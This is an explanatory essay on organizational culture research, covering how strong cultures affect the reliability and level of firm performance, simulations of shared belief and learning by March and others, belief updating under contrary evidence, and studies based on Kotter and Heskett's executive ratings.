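# Strong corporate cultures, reliable performance and failure to adapt to change

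## What a strong culture is, and what reliable performance means

Organizational culture, usually called corporate culture in a company, is the set of values and norms that an organization's members share. *Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate of more than 4,600 articles on the subject. Much of this research is about whether a company performs better when its members agree on their values and care about them. The answer seems to depend on the company's surroundings. Jesper Sørensen, an organizational sociologist, found in 2002 that in stable industries, firms with strong cultures had steadier results than other firms, but that this advantage faded as the industry became less stable. The finding matters for any company whose founders built it around firm beliefs, including the laboratories that develop the most capable AI models, such as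 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Consensus, intensity and content

In 1996, Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman defined a culture as a system of shared values, which define what is important, and norms, which define how members ought to think and behave. Much of this research uses their definition. Norms differ from rules, such as a written limit on travel expenses. Colleagues enforce a norm when they frown at someone for flying business class.

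A strong culture, in the same tradition, is a set of values and norms that members share widely and hold firmly. In *Paradigm lost* (2016), Chatman and O'Reilly treat these two qualities as separate dimensions, consensus and intensity, and add a third, content. Consensus is how far members agree about the organization's norms, whatever those norms are. Intensity is how forcefully members hold and enforce a particular norm, and a good sign of it is whether they will reproach a colleague who breaks it. Content is the behavior a norm requires, such as being careful or experimenting. Researchers assess consensus across a broad range of norms but intensity one norm at a time. According to Chatman and colleagues, a strong-culture firm typically has only one or two norms that its members hold intensely.

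To illustrate the combinations, suppose several firms that make lifts each have the sentence "we check each other's work" in their staff handbook.

At Harrow, nearly everyone agrees that checking comes first. If a fitter signs off a brake without checking it, the fitters nearby object before any supervisor knows. Consensus and intensity are both high, so Harrow has a strong culture.

Employees at Tolland all give the same answer when asked what management values, but nobody minds when someone skips the check on a Friday afternoon. Chatman and colleagues call this combination of high consensus and low intensity a "vacuous" culture. In *Leading by Leveraging Culture*, Chatman and Cha (2003) consider it more common than high intensity with low consensus, and attribute it partly to companies that pay lip service to culture because it is in fashion.

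Pell has the opposite mixture, high intensity and low consensus, which researchers call "warring factions". Its factory workers care passionately about checking, its designers care just as much about speed, and each group thinks the other is ruining the firm. Chatman and Cha see this in many high-technology firms, where marketing staff want the features that customers request and engineers want elegant designs.

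At Quayle, people follow their own habits and care little about what others do. Both measures are low, so the culture is weak.

Another hypothetical firm, Marlow, matches Harrow in consensus and intensity but not in content. Its central norm is to try something untested every month, and colleagues tease anyone who brings a safe design to a meeting. A visitor who had seen twenty people doing the same thing at Harrow would see twenty people doing different things at Marlow, and might conclude that the firm had no common culture. But people can conform to a norm without behaving alike. Chatman and colleagues give the example of the chip maker Intel, where the norm of "constructive confrontation" obliged people to argue with one another and challenge current practice.

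The word "strong" is also ambiguous, and many writers use it as praise. Kotrba, Gillespie and colleagues (2012), in *Do consistent corporate cultures have better business performance?*, distinguish this use, in which "strong" means roughly "good", from the use in which it means "shared". The claim that strong cultures bring success can be tested if "strong" means "shared", but it is circular if a strong culture is by definition the culture of a successful firm.

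Even then, researchers measure different things. Kotrba and colleagues list three methods: calculating how much employees' questionnaire answers vary, asking employees whether they think their colleagues share core values, and asking them how well the parts of the organization fit together. Low variation is direct evidence of consensus but weak evidence of intensity, so Tolland could score as high as Harrow. Official statements of values are an even poorer guide. A study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* found that the values a company proclaims appear irrelevant to its performance, but that performance was stronger where employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. The University of Chicago's business school presents the study under the heading *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance*.

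### Why a strong culture might help

A handful of management books popularized the idea that culture drives results in the early 1980s, above all Terrence Deal and Allan Kennedy's *Corporate Cultures* and Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman's *In Search of Excellence*, both from 1982. American managers were worried about Japanese competitors, and commentators credited part of Japan's higher productivity to consensus decision-making and the careful management of people. In *Bringing Corporate Culture To the Bottom Line* (1984), Denison complained that there was still "little solid evidence" on culture and performance. He compared 34 large American firms and reported that those with participative cultures had, on average, nearly twice the return on investment of the others. But his survey measured the content of each firm's culture, such as how well it organized work and how far employees took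 part in decisions, and not whether members agreed with one another. The belief that culture matters is still common among executives. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Set in Stone* (2026), cite a survey in which 91% of North American chief executives and finance chiefs considered culture highly important.

Researchers give three main reasons for expecting a benefit from a strong culture, and they have worked out informal control most fully. Employees who share a norm watch and correct each other, so managers need to do less of it. Chatman and Cha give an example from the department store Nordstrom, where Chatman was shopping for shoes. When one salesman could not find her size, another, Howard, found the pair at a competitor, Macy's, and arranged overnight delivery at Nordstrom's expense. She then overheard Howard, who was not the first salesman's boss, telling him that he had let everyone down.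 Chatman and Cha argue that rules could hardly have produced this, because outstanding service depends on handling situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

This example is one customer's anecdote, and the same mechanism can also work against the employer. Chatman and Cha also describe a classic study of Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, where workers had a firm norm about how much work to do in a day and shunned colleagues who did too little or too much. This informal control was highly effective, and it held output down.

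Another reason is that when people agree on the company's goals, the decisions they make separately can fit together. Southwest Airlines is the usual example. Its strategy of cheap, short, frequent flights was widely known, and staff in different jobs helped get each aircraft ready for its next flight quickly. Chatman and Cha give a turnaround time of 15 minutes, compared with an average of 35 for competitors, and about 12 hours of use per aircraft per day, compared with about 9 for the industry. It is hard to say how much of this is due to culture, since Southwest also flew a single type of aircraft on short routes, and both make a fast turnaround easier.

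A strong culture can also motivate employees. Shared ideals can give work a meaning beyond the pay, and people whom a company trusts to act on them tend to feel that the results are their own. Nordstrom, for example, told new employees simply to use their good judgment. Economists have reached a similar position from contract theory, since no contract can list everything an employee should do, least of all in an event like the COVID-19 pandemic. *Set in Stone* draws on work by David Kreps and Eric Van den Steen to argue that when shared beliefs fill this gap, the firm can delegate more and monitor less, and employees are more satisfied and put in more effort.

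These reasons predict different kinds of benefit. Extra effort should raise a firm's average results. Informal control and agreed goals should also narrow the range of what employees do, which should make results more predictable whether or not they are higher.

### The level of performance and its variance

Take two more invented firms, Linden and Corran, and suppose that these are their yearly returns on assets before interest payments.

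| Year | Linden | Corran |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | −4% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 24% |
| 6 | 11% | 2% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

Linden and Corran have the same level of performance but different variances. The variance is the average of the squared gaps between each year's return and the average return. It is about 0.7 for Linden and about 118 for Corran. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to read because it is in percentage points, like the returns. It is 0.8 for Linden and 10.8 for Corran.

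A firm's performance is reliable when it varies little from the level one would have predicted for that firm, given such things as its industry and its past. If a firm's returns climb from 5% to 15% in equal yearly steps, they range widely around their 10% average. But the firm is perfectly reliable, because anyone who knew the trend could have forecast each return.

Reliable performance matters to investors because a loss shrinks the base on which later gains build. If each firm started with $100 and reinvested everything it earned, Linden would have about $177 after six years and Corran about $172. A supplier that has bought machines to serve Corran in its good years will have them standing idle in the bad ones, and may wait a long time for payment. Reliability also affects a firm's survival. If both firms owed interest equal to 3% of their assets every year, Linden could always pay it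 out of that year's earnings. Corran would fall short in three years out of six, and one impatient lender could put it out of business even though its average earnings are respectable.

Variance can sometimes help a firm. Corran also had the best single year of the two firms, by a wide margin. When only the winner gets paid, as in a race for a patent, a firm with erratic results may have the better chance of coming first.

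### Exploitation, exploration and two orders of learning

A company can be reliable because it keeps repeating what it does well, but that repetition may become a problem once conditions change. The standard terms for this come from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). Exploitation is improving and repeating what an organization already knows how to do. Exploration is searching for new methods, technologies or goals whose returns are uncertain. An organization needs both, but they compete for the same money and attention.

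March argues that organizations tend to favour exploitation over exploration even when they should not. The returns from exploitation are more certain, arrive sooner, and occur closer to the people who did the work, so an organization that learns from experience quickly gets clear evidence in its favour. Improving at a familiar activity makes it more rewarding, which leads to more practice and further improvement. An organization can become so good at an inferior method that a better one it has barely tried looks worse.

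The brokerage Charles Schwab shows the difference between exploitation and exploration. In late 1995, as Chatman and Cha recount, a research group there wrote software that let the firm's computer systems exchange data. The engineers doubted that they could get the chief information officer, Dawn Lepore, excited about it, so they added a simple web-based share trade as a demonstration. Lepore happened to bring Schwab himself along, and both immediately saw its value. A separate team had a commercial product within three months. Two weeks after its launch, the service had 25,000 subscribers, the target for the whole year, and by 1998 the firm held 30% of the online market. The web trade was unplanned exploration, whereas speeding up the existing ways of taking orders would have been exploitation.

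Chatman and Cha conclude that norms of openness and urgency get good ideas into use. The example can also be read less favorably, because the team reported directly to the company's president, David Pottruck, who wanted it "unshackled from the larger bureaucracy". This suggests that he expected the rest of the firm to slow it down.

Sørensen uses a related pair of terms, which he credits to Theresa Lant and Stephen Mezias. Their *An Organizational Learning Model of Convergence and Reorientation* (1992) deals with the difficulty of staying both efficient and flexible. First-order learning adjusts routines within existing assumptions, while second-order learning revises the assumptions themselves. For a mid-1990s brokerage that assumed most customers would trade by telephone or at a branch, first-order learning meant answering calls faster and training staff better. Second-order learning meant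 giving up that assumption and the fees and branch plans based on it. The two pairs of terms overlap but are not equivalent. A brokerage that tried telephone trading in an unfamiliar country would be exploring, but it could keep all its assumptions about how customers trade.

### Three claims about strong cultures under change

Critics of strong cultures make three different claims about what happens when an industry becomes volatile, and researchers often merge them. For example, Chatman and colleagues write that Sørensen linked strong cultures to "less reliable and ultimately weaker financial results" in turbulent environments, although his result concerned reliability, not weaker results.

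One claim is that strong-culture firms have less variable results than other firms in a calm industry, but not in a volatile one. The evidence for this has to be about variance, because average returns could stay the same while reliability falls. Linden's returns could widen from a range of 9% to 11% to a range of −5% to 25% and still average 10%.

A harsher claim is that, under change, firms with strong cultures earn less on average than comparable firms with weaker ones. Linden might earn 4% a year, as steadily as ever, while its rivals earned 8%.

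The remaining claim is that firms with strong cultures learn more slowly, meaning that they take longer to notice that a belief is wrong and to change the policies based on it. Financial accounts are a poor measure of this because a firm with loyal customers or a good patent can be wrong for years and stay profitable, while a quick learner may earn less for a time because experiments cost money. Evidence has to come from what members believed and when they changed course, or from models of learning that leave out profit, such as March's simulation of shared beliefs. In that simulation, members who adopted the organization's beliefs quickly ended up with less accurate ones.

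## Formal models of shared belief and learning

The claim that strong-culture firms learn more slowly draws heavily on a computer simulation in March's 1991 article on exploration and exploitation. The simulation includes only facts about the outside world and an organization's beliefs about them, leaving out customers, products and profits, so March could count exactly how many beliefs were true. Although such a simulation cannot show how real companies behave, it can show that a result follows from certain assumptions, and a reader can then ask how well those assumptions fit a particular company.

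### An organization and its code

The world in March's simulation consists of 30 facts, each with an equal chance of being 1 or −1. They could be yes-or-no questions about a market, such as whether customers will buy a product without seeing it. Fifty members each hold a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every fact. March assigned them at random, so the average member starts out right about a third of the facts, wrong about a third and undecided about the rest.

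The organization also has a "code", March's word for its accepted beliefs. A real organization would keep these in its procedures, norms and rules. The code contains no beliefs at the start.

The members learn from the code in every period. A member whose belief differs from an opinion in the code adopts that opinion with probability p1, the socialization rate. Nearly all dissenters switch within one period if p1 is 0.9, but a dissenter takes ten periods on average if p1 is 0.1 and the code stays the same.

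The code also changes in response to the members. March picks out the members who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of this better-informed group disagrees with the code about a fact, the code switches to their view with probability

1 − (1 − p2)^k

where p2 is the learning rate of the code and k is the number in the group who disagree with it minus the number who agree. Suppose the group has ten members, of whom seven disagree with the code and three agree, so that k is 4. The chance of a switch is then 94% if p2 is 0.5, and 34% if p2 is 0.1.

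Members never observe the world directly, and the better-informed group passes on its false beliefs along with its true ones. A company does something similar when it promotes people with good results and then copies all their habits, useful or not.

Each adjustment removes a difference between the members and the code. Eventually all their beliefs coincide, and then nothing more changes. March ran each combination of settings 80 times and recorded the share of facts on which the final beliefs were right. That share is always about 70% or more in the results he plotted for different learning rates, although the average member began with a third. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, considers it an important and neglected point in March's article that a suitably organized group can learn even where its members could learn nothing alone.

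But the group learned less when its members adopted the code quickly, because the code can improve only through people who disagree with it. Suppose the code contains a false belief and 20 of the 50 members hold the true one. After one period, about two of those 20 will still hold it if the socialization rate is 0.9, compared with about 18 if the rate is 0.1. If enough of those 18 belong to the better-informed group, the code may change. Each convert usually gains, because the code is closer to the truth than the average member is, but the organization loses someone it could have learned from.

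The best results by far came from combining a code that learned quickly with members who learned slowly. When the members learned quickly, a slow-learning code did better, presumably because a quick code's mistakes would reach everybody before the better-informed members could correct them.

All these runs end in complete agreement, so March's result is about how fast an organization reaches consensus, not whether it does. The model captures intensity only indirectly, if a high socialization rate represents strong pressure to conform.

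March also tried mixing fast learners, with a rate of 0.9, and slow learners, with a rate of 0.1. A mixed population ended up knowing more than one in which everyone learned at the mixed population's average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit because they copied each improvement as soon as it reached the code. Individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some who do.

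### Newcomers and a changing world

March next allowed members to leave. In each period every member had the same chance of leaving, and a recruit with random beliefs replaced anyone who did. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, so turnover lowered members' average knowledge. Its effect on the code depended on the socialization rate. If members learned slowly, turnover made the code less accurate, because the organization made too little use of its existing knowledge. If they learned quickly, moderate turnover made the code more accurate, because recruits occasionally knew something that was not in the code, while most of what veterans knew was already there.

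Turnover mattered most when the facts could change. March gave each of the 30 facts a 2% chance of flipping in every period, so about three flipped every five periods. Without turnover, the accuracy of the code rose to a moderate level and then fell until it was no better than chance. Once the members and the code all agree, they have nothing to learn from one another, so their beliefs stay the same even when the facts change. If an organization's beliefs stopped changing when 90% were right, about 60% would be right after 35 periods and about 55% after 50, compared with 50% from guessing. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving in every period, about five recruits joined per period and the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

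The decline is so complete partly because the members in March's model have no other source of information about the outside world, whereas a real company has sales figures and customer complaints. Rodan's extension of the simulation partly addresses this by letting members experiment, which he represents as random changes to their beliefs. In his results, experimentation helped a great deal, though too much of it did harm, and low turnover again offset the effects of fast socialization. The organization also did better when performance, rather than seniority, determined whose beliefs shaped its policy. In a rapidly changing environment, recent performance was a better guide than a long track record.

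Rodan also argued that managers can encourage experiments and still leave the main beliefs untested. If they permit experiments only on questions the organization has not settled, everyone will examine the same gaps instead of checking the consensus. A company with a large research budget could therefore still be slow to discover that a basic assumption had become false.

The benefit of turnover depends on what the recruits believe. In March's simulation they arrived with random beliefs, and he noted that recruits whose beliefs were already close to the organization's code would be much less useful. Many companies, however, deliberately look for recruits who already share their beliefs.

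### How members come to agree

In *Keeping the Faith*, also published in 1991, J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll modeled cultural transmission by combining hiring, turnover and growth with a rule for socialization, in which members respond both to the culture that management promotes and to their colleagues' beliefs. Brahm and Poblete (2024) explain in *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance* that the original purpose was to compare the cultures that emerge in different kinds of organization, such as Japanese firms with long-term employment, government bureaucracies and American firms with looser ties to their staff. Harrison and Carroll could study how long a culture took to settle and how uniform it became. They did not model its effect on performance, so their results cannot show whether a uniform culture is an advantage.

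Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* presents a later version in which every member can influence every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how similar the two people are. If similarity makes people more influential with one another, a newcomer with an unusual view will have less and less effect on colleagues who already agree with each other. The newcomer could stay for years without giving the organization the benefit that March found in turnover.

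The economist Eric Van den Steen gave a reason why firms would hire people who agree with them. In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), he assumed that people can disagree about the best course of action even when they have the same information, and that they act on their own beliefs. Suppose a founder is 90% sure that her software company should sell subscriptions rather than permanent licenses. By her own estimate, a sales manager who agrees with her has a 90% chance of making the right choice, and one who prefers licenses has a 10% chance. She will pay more for the one who agrees. Candidates also sort themselves by belief, since someone who prefers licenses expects the company to do badly and would rather work elsewhere.

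Agreement arises in this example only because everyone wants competent colleagues and judges competence by their own beliefs. Nobody flatters the founder, and she does not punish dissent. The effect is stronger for jobs that involve important decisions, because the founder has little reason to care whether a receptionist agrees with her about licenses.

Shared experience then reduces the remaining differences in belief. Everyone at the company sees how the subscriptions sell but can't see how licenses would have sold. If subscriptions do well, the staff all become more confident in them, although they have learned little about licenses.

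The founder's beliefs can outlast her because the people she hired apply the same test when they hire others, and they may also choose her successor. Newcomers learn from a record that her decisions produced, so even an open-minded recruit sees mainly evidence about subscriptions. Company histories are needed to learn how long founding beliefs last in practice.

Van den Steen's account also suggests that a strong culture can result from success, which casts doubt on the usual view that agreement makes a firm successful. The founder might have a rival who is just as sure that licenses are better and hires just as selectively. If customers turn out to want subscriptions, then after five years the founder's employees will have watched their shared belief succeed, while some of the rival's will have begun to doubt theirs and others will have left. A researcher who surveyed both companies then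 would find a strong culture at the profitable one and a weak culture at the other, even though both started out equally united and the difference in profit came entirely from whose belief was right.

In reverse causation, good results produce the strong culture. This possibility complicates research on reliability, since several years of steady success could make employees agree more. Measuring culture before performance reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, because a firm that was already successful may simply continue to succeed.

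Even when shared beliefs benefit a firm, they can reduce its interest in checking them. In *Culture Clash*, also from 2010, Van den Steen concluded that agreement leads people to experiment less and collect less information. When everyone is already confident of the answer, paying for a test seems wasteful.

### First place and sudden failure

In the second model of his 1991 article, March treats an organization's performance on any occasion as a random draw from a distribution. More knowledge often raises the distribution's average and reduces its variance, because people who have mastered a task make fewer errors. Whether a firm that is both better and more reliable wins more often depends on how many rivals it has.

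Suppose each rival's results follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A more disciplined firm has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Against one rival, it wins about two times in three. Against 100 rivals, its chance of coming first is less than one in a thousand, whereas a firm just like the others would have one chance in 101. This is because the best of 100 rivals usually has an exceptional result, which the disciplined firm almost never has.

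March found that reliability helps a firm that only needs to avoid coming last. A strong culture could therefore be good for a company that needs to survive and bad for one that must outperform many competitors, even if it affects both companies' performance in the same way. This disadvantage would exist even in a perfectly stable industry, so it is separate from the claim that strong cultures become less reliable when conditions change.

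In March's model, knowledge makes failure less likely. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2023), in *Corporate Culture and Organizational Fragility*, instead model a firm that can depend on its culture so heavily that a small disturbance halts the work. They represent a project as a tree of tasks, in which each task needs the results of others. In their example, a marketing analyst who wants to test a new feature with a survey needs technical specifications from an engineer and prices from a data analyst. The data analyst in turn needs records from the accounting staff and code from a developer.

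They define the strength of a culture as the probability, π, that any given collaboration works. This is a different meaning of "strong" from the one used so far, since it concerns how well the culture supports cooperation and not how far members agree. Each task requires m types of input, and n colleagues could supply each type. If the tree goes on without end, the probability r of completing a task satisfies

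r = (1 − (1 − πr)^n)^m

A colleague provides a usable input with probability πr, because the colleague must complete the subtask and the collaboration must work. All n colleagues fail with probability (1 − πr)^n, so the probability of getting one type of input is 1 − (1 − πr)^n, and the probability of getting all m types is [1 − (1 − πr)^n]^m.

If each task needs two types of input and two colleagues could supply each input, the formula gives a critical value for π of about 84.4%. The firm completes 86% of its projects when collaborations work 85% of the time, but none when they work 84% of the time. Missing inputs at one level cause more missing inputs at the next, and below the critical value these losses keep growing. If each task needs only one type of input, success declines gradually as collaborations become less dependable.

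Elliott and colleagues argue that a large firm whose culture depends on voluntary effort will end up just above the critical value below which output drops sharply, even though it would be better off well above it. Maintaining a culture takes work, such as explaining expectations to new colleagues or documenting what one has done. One person among thousands has almost no influence on the culture as a whole, so the effort is normally not worth that person's while. It becomes worthwhile only just above the critical value, where a tiny change in culture has a huge effect on the firm's output. If the culture were much safer, people would leave the effort to others. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

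In this position, a merger or a new chief executive could be enough to make the firm's production fail. After a merger, two firms may have to adopt a single culture that suits at least one of them less well than its old one did. If employees can compensate with extra effort, production continues, but if they cannot or do not have time, complex work fails. Elliott and colleagues note that strong-culture companies often seem to appoint leaders from within, and that share prices often fall when a strong leader leaves unexpectedly. Both observations fit their theory, though share prices might also fall simply because the company has lost a good leader.

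How abruptly success falls depends on the depth of the tree. With six levels of collaboration instead of an endless number, the same formula gives a success rate that drops only from 89% to 86% when the share of collaborations that work falls from 85% to 84%. A larger shock would still be serious. If collaborations worked only 75% of the time, a six-level project would succeed in 34% of cases if each task needed two types of input, compared with 89% if each needed one. The model therefore supports the claim that complex work is sensitive to its culture more strongly than the claim that a small shock could make an ordinary company fail completely.

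A firm can absorb larger shocks if its culture is good enough without voluntary effort, or if people invest enough in their working relationships with particular colleagues. In the model, the shock damages cooperation inside the firm and the level of performance falls suddenly, whether or not the industry has changed. This does not involve anyone clinging to an outdated belief.

### When shared beliefs help a firm adapt

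Brahm and Poblete reach a more favorable conclusion about culture and change. In their model, an organization's environment may change in any period, and only one method suits each state of the environment. Members who use the right method earn 1 before costs, and the others earn nothing. Members can find the right method themselves ("innovation") or copy what a random colleague did in the previous period ("following tradition"). Innovation costs more than copying but always works, whereas a copied method may be wrong or out of date.

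Suppose the right method yields 1, innovating reduces a member's payoff by 0.5, copying reduces it by 0.1, and 90% of members currently have the right method. If the environment hasn't changed, an innovator earns 0.5 and a copier earns 0.8 on average. If it has just changed, the innovator still earns 0.5, but the copier loses 0.1. Everyone would like to copy when the environment is stable and innovate after it changes, but it is hard to know whether it has changed.

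Members therefore rely on a signal, such as the number of sales they have lost. A high number suggests a change, and each member innovates if the signal exceeds a threshold. Culture matters because shared beliefs about the market affect how well members can interpret the signal. Brahm and Poblete describe a sales force that believes all customers care only about price. When sales fall because customers have started to care more about quality, its members are likely to misread the reason. A sales force that knows some customers want quality is more likely to notice the shift.

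The signal has an average of 1 when nothing has changed and a higher average when something has. The more accurate the shared beliefs, the higher that second average. Suppose members innovate whenever the signal exceeds 3. About 5% of them will then innovate unnecessarily in a quiet period. After a change, 22% will react at once if the signal averages 2, and 74% will if it averages 10. After ten more quiet periods, 53% of members in the less perceptive organization would have the right method, compared with 84% in the more perceptive one.

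Accurate beliefs also make tradition more useful, because colleagues are more likely to have a method worth copying. Brahm and Poblete found that adaptation and performance both improved as beliefs became more accurate. More intense prosocial values, meaning a stronger emphasis on helping colleagues, encouraged people to teach one another. This made copying easier, which improved performance up to a point. Beyond that point, copying became so attractive that too few members innovated, and performance fell.

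Brahm and Poblete's model reverses March's conclusion because it assumes a different source of new knowledge. In March's model, members cannot observe the world, so the organization can correct a belief only if somebody already holds a different one. In Brahm and Poblete's model, any member who spends the necessary resources can discover the right method, so exploration remains possible even if all members have identical beliefs about the market. Which model fits a company better depends on whether an employee who shares the prevailing view can still run a test that would prove it wrong, and whether colleagues would copy the result.

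Brahm and Poblete's comparison also differs from March's, because every organization in their model has complete consensus and only the accuracy of that consensus varies. They show that a firm is better off with accurate shared beliefs than with inaccurate ones, but not that agreement itself helps it adapt. Members also cannot tell how accurate their beliefs are, and Brahm and Poblete acknowledge that such beliefs are difficult or even impossible to falsify. To act on the result, leaders would already have to know which beliefs were right.

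The accuracy of the beliefs also stays constant in the model while the environment changes. This is reasonable if customers move from caring about price to caring about quality and the firm already knows that both matter. It is less reasonable if customers stop buying through salespeople altogether. The beliefs that helped everyone interpret earlier changes would then be out of date, and all the members would misread the signal together. The firm would need second-order learning, which the model leaves out.

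Culture can also help a company adapt, according to a 2021 paper by Robert Gibbons and colleagues. People who share principles such as "prioritize customers" know what to expect from one another when circumstances change, so they can move to a new arrangement together. Brahm and Poblete object that this assumes everyone recognizes the change immediately. The two accounts deal with different stages, since a company has to notice a change before it can coordinate a response.

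### Firm beliefs and biased handling of evidence

The members in March's simulation either hold a belief or do not, so the simulation cannot represent how sure they are. Confidence matters because a group that is slow to change its mind may have started out very sure, or it may be giving too little weight to the evidence against its belief.

Suppose several teams believe customers will stay loyal after a price rise. Each month's sales figures either support this belief or count against it, and a contrary month is twice as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. A team that is 95% sure puts the odds at 19 to 1 in favor of the belief. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each contrary month should halve those odds, provided the months are independent pieces of evidence.

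A confident team starts at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Each contrary month halves those odds, to 9.5, 4.75, 2.4, 1.2 and then 0.6 to 1, so the team drops below even odds after five contrary months. A tentative team starts at 60%, or 1.5 to 1, and drops to 0.75 to 1 after a single contrary month. Both teams treat the evidence the same way and differ only in their starting points, or priors.

A dismissive team also starts at 95% confidence, but treats each contrary month as only 1.41 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. Two contrary months therefore lower its confidence about as much as one should, and its confidence falls below 50% only after nine.

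| Contrary months | Confident team | Tentative team | Dismissive team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 43% | 93% |
| 2 | 83% | 27% | 91% |
| 3 | 70% | 16% | 87% |
| 4 | 54% | 9% | 83% |
| 5 | 37% | 4% | 77% |
| 9 | 4% | Below 1% | 46% |

The confident team's slowness to change its mind is not in itself a fault. A month's results sometimes contradict a true belief, and the tentative team then gives up that belief after one bad month. The confident team may still lack good grounds for its 95% confidence. If the company hired the team's members because they shared the belief, their agreement is poor evidence that the belief is true.

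An outsider who knows only when a team changed its mind cannot tell a strong prior from biased handling of evidence. A team that began 99.7% sure and gave every observation its full weight would also need nine contrary months to change its mind. Telling the two apart requires knowing how sure the team was before and after particular observations. One contrary month moves the confident team from 95% to 90%, but moves the dismissive team from 95% to only 93%. It also helps to ask people in advance how much a bad month would count against their belief, and then see whether they keep to their answer when one arrives.

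Giving evidence less weight is not always biased. The sales figures may be unreliable, or several bad months may have a single cause, such as a strike at a supplier, and so should not count as separate observations. But the same caution should apply to good news. Suppose there are five favorable months, each twice as likely if the belief is true, and five contrary months, each twice as likely if it is false. The evidence balances out, and the confident team remains 95% sure. If the dismissive team gives the favorable months their full weight but continues to discount the contrary ones, it ends up 99% sure.

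## Company accounts and culture ratings by competitors' executives

To test whether strong cultures make real companies' performance steadier, researchers need a measure of each company's culture and several years of its results, which they can get from published accounts. The best-known studies of this kind all measure culture with the same survey, which John Kotter and James Heskett of Harvard Business School carried out for their 1992 book *Corporate Culture and Performance*.

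### Asking executives about their rivals

Kotter and Heskett compared the cultures of 207 large companies by asking executives to rate other firms in their industry rather than their own. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of their book, the study covered 22 industries over 11 years. Sørensen, who later used the same data, counted 21 industries.

According to Chatman and colleagues, the executives judged each rival on three indicators. The first was whether its managers commonly spoke of the company's style or way of doing things. The second was whether the company had made its values known through a creed and consistently tried to get managers to follow it. The third was whether it ran on long-standing policies and practices, not just those of the current chief executive.

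For example, a brewery's sales director might have competed with another brewery, Marsh, for 20 years and hired several of its former managers, who all talk about "the Marsh way". He could say something useful about Marsh's culture, and he would have less reason to flatter it than Marsh's own managers do. But if he had never visited Marsh's bottling plant during a night shift, he wouldn't know whether the people there care about the Marsh way or have even heard of it.

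Sørensen acknowledged that the ratings do not directly measure agreement within a firm. A high rating means that competitors' executives associate the firm with a distinctive way of doing things. Chatman and colleagues think the ratings measure a mixture of consensus and intensity, because talk of a common style suggests consensus and consistently enforced policies suggest intensity.

This mixture makes some firms hard to classify. At Tolland, the lift maker, everyone knows what management values but nobody enforces it. Rivals might still give it a high rating because they have seen its creed and its training courses. Marlow's central norm is to try something untested every month, and its employees hold that norm as firmly as Harrow's employees hold theirs, but Marlow might get a low rating because its rivals see few long-standing policies there.

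Kotter and Heskett found that firms rated as having stronger cultures had somewhat better long-term financial performance on average, but the relation was modest. Heskett told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that companies with strong cultures had included both good and bad performers, so he and Kotter first concluded that there might be no relationship. They later decided that the good performers had cultures that were adaptable as well as strong. One pair they examined was Hewlett-Packard, which had a strong, adaptive culture and good results, and IBM, which had a strong culture and poor results.

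In a comparison like this, anyone who already knows which company did well may be inclined to call its culture adaptable. It is also unclear how long that label stays accurate. By the time of the interview, Heskett was worried that Hewlett-Packard was destroying its culture by bringing in one outsider after another. A fairer test would measure the norm of adaptability first and the company's results afterwards, as later researchers did with employee surveys.

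The publisher, Simon & Schuster, presented the book as a challenge to the belief that strong cultures create excellent performance. According to its description, Kotter and Heskett found that unhealthy cultures emerge especially easily in firms that have been very successful. If so, a simple comparison of culture and performance could reflect the effect of performance on culture rather than the effect of culture on performance.

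Heskett later made a much bolder claim about average performance, telling CFO that in some companies culture can explain up to half of the difference in operating income compared with similar organizations. He based his estimate on employee loyalty, productivity, customer loyalty and how often employees and customers recommended the company. But organizations had only about a third of the information he needed readily available, and he had to fill some of the gaps with assumptions. O'Reilly, Caldwell and colleagues (2014) were more cautious. In *The Promise and Problems of Organizational Culture*, they found "surprisingly thin" evidence for the common beliefs that senior leaders determine a culture and that culture affects an organization's results.

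### How competition changes the value of culture

The sociologist Ronald Burt and three colleagues suspected that a strong culture might matter a lot in some industries and very little in others. In *Contingent Organization as a Network Theory* (1994), they combined Kotter and Heskett's data with data on the network structure of each firm's market. They found that a strong culture gave firms no advantage in one market but was an asset in more competitive ones. They then used data on other markets to predict how closely culture and performance would be related there, and inferred that the correlation was strong in the American economy, especially in manufacturing.

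An article by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, illustrates the finding with two consultants who study whether a strong culture improves performance. One has contacts in the beverage industry, where competition is low, and picks ten beverage firms. She finds no benefit from a strong culture and tells her clients not to spend money on culture. The other picks ten apparel firms, which compete fiercely, and finds that those with strong cultures perform better. Each consultant's advice is sound for the industry studied but wrong for the other. Early research on culture could have produced contradictory results in the same way.

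Burt needed a good measure of competition, and market share is often misleading. The largest American real estate firms handle only a small proportion of sales, so the industry looks highly competitive, but its high profits suggest that sellers coordinate in ways that market share does not measure. The Chicago Booth article mentions personal referrals, dominant local brokerages and city and state regulation.

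Burt, Guilarte and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, contingency, and the external structure of markets*, therefore inferred how much "effective competition" an industry had from its performance and its dealings with suppliers and customers. If an industry's profit margins are higher than its visible structure would predict, producers are probably competing less than they appear to be. The measure adjusts automatically for events such as the shock of imports in 1982. Falling margins would reveal foreign competition even in an industry that might look sheltered because it has only four domestic producers.

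Burt and colleagues warn that an unobserved variable like this one is easier to misinterpret than an observed one. High margins might come from patents or popular brands as well as from tacit cooperation, so it would be unclear whether culture mattered less because competition was weak or because patents and brands mattered more.

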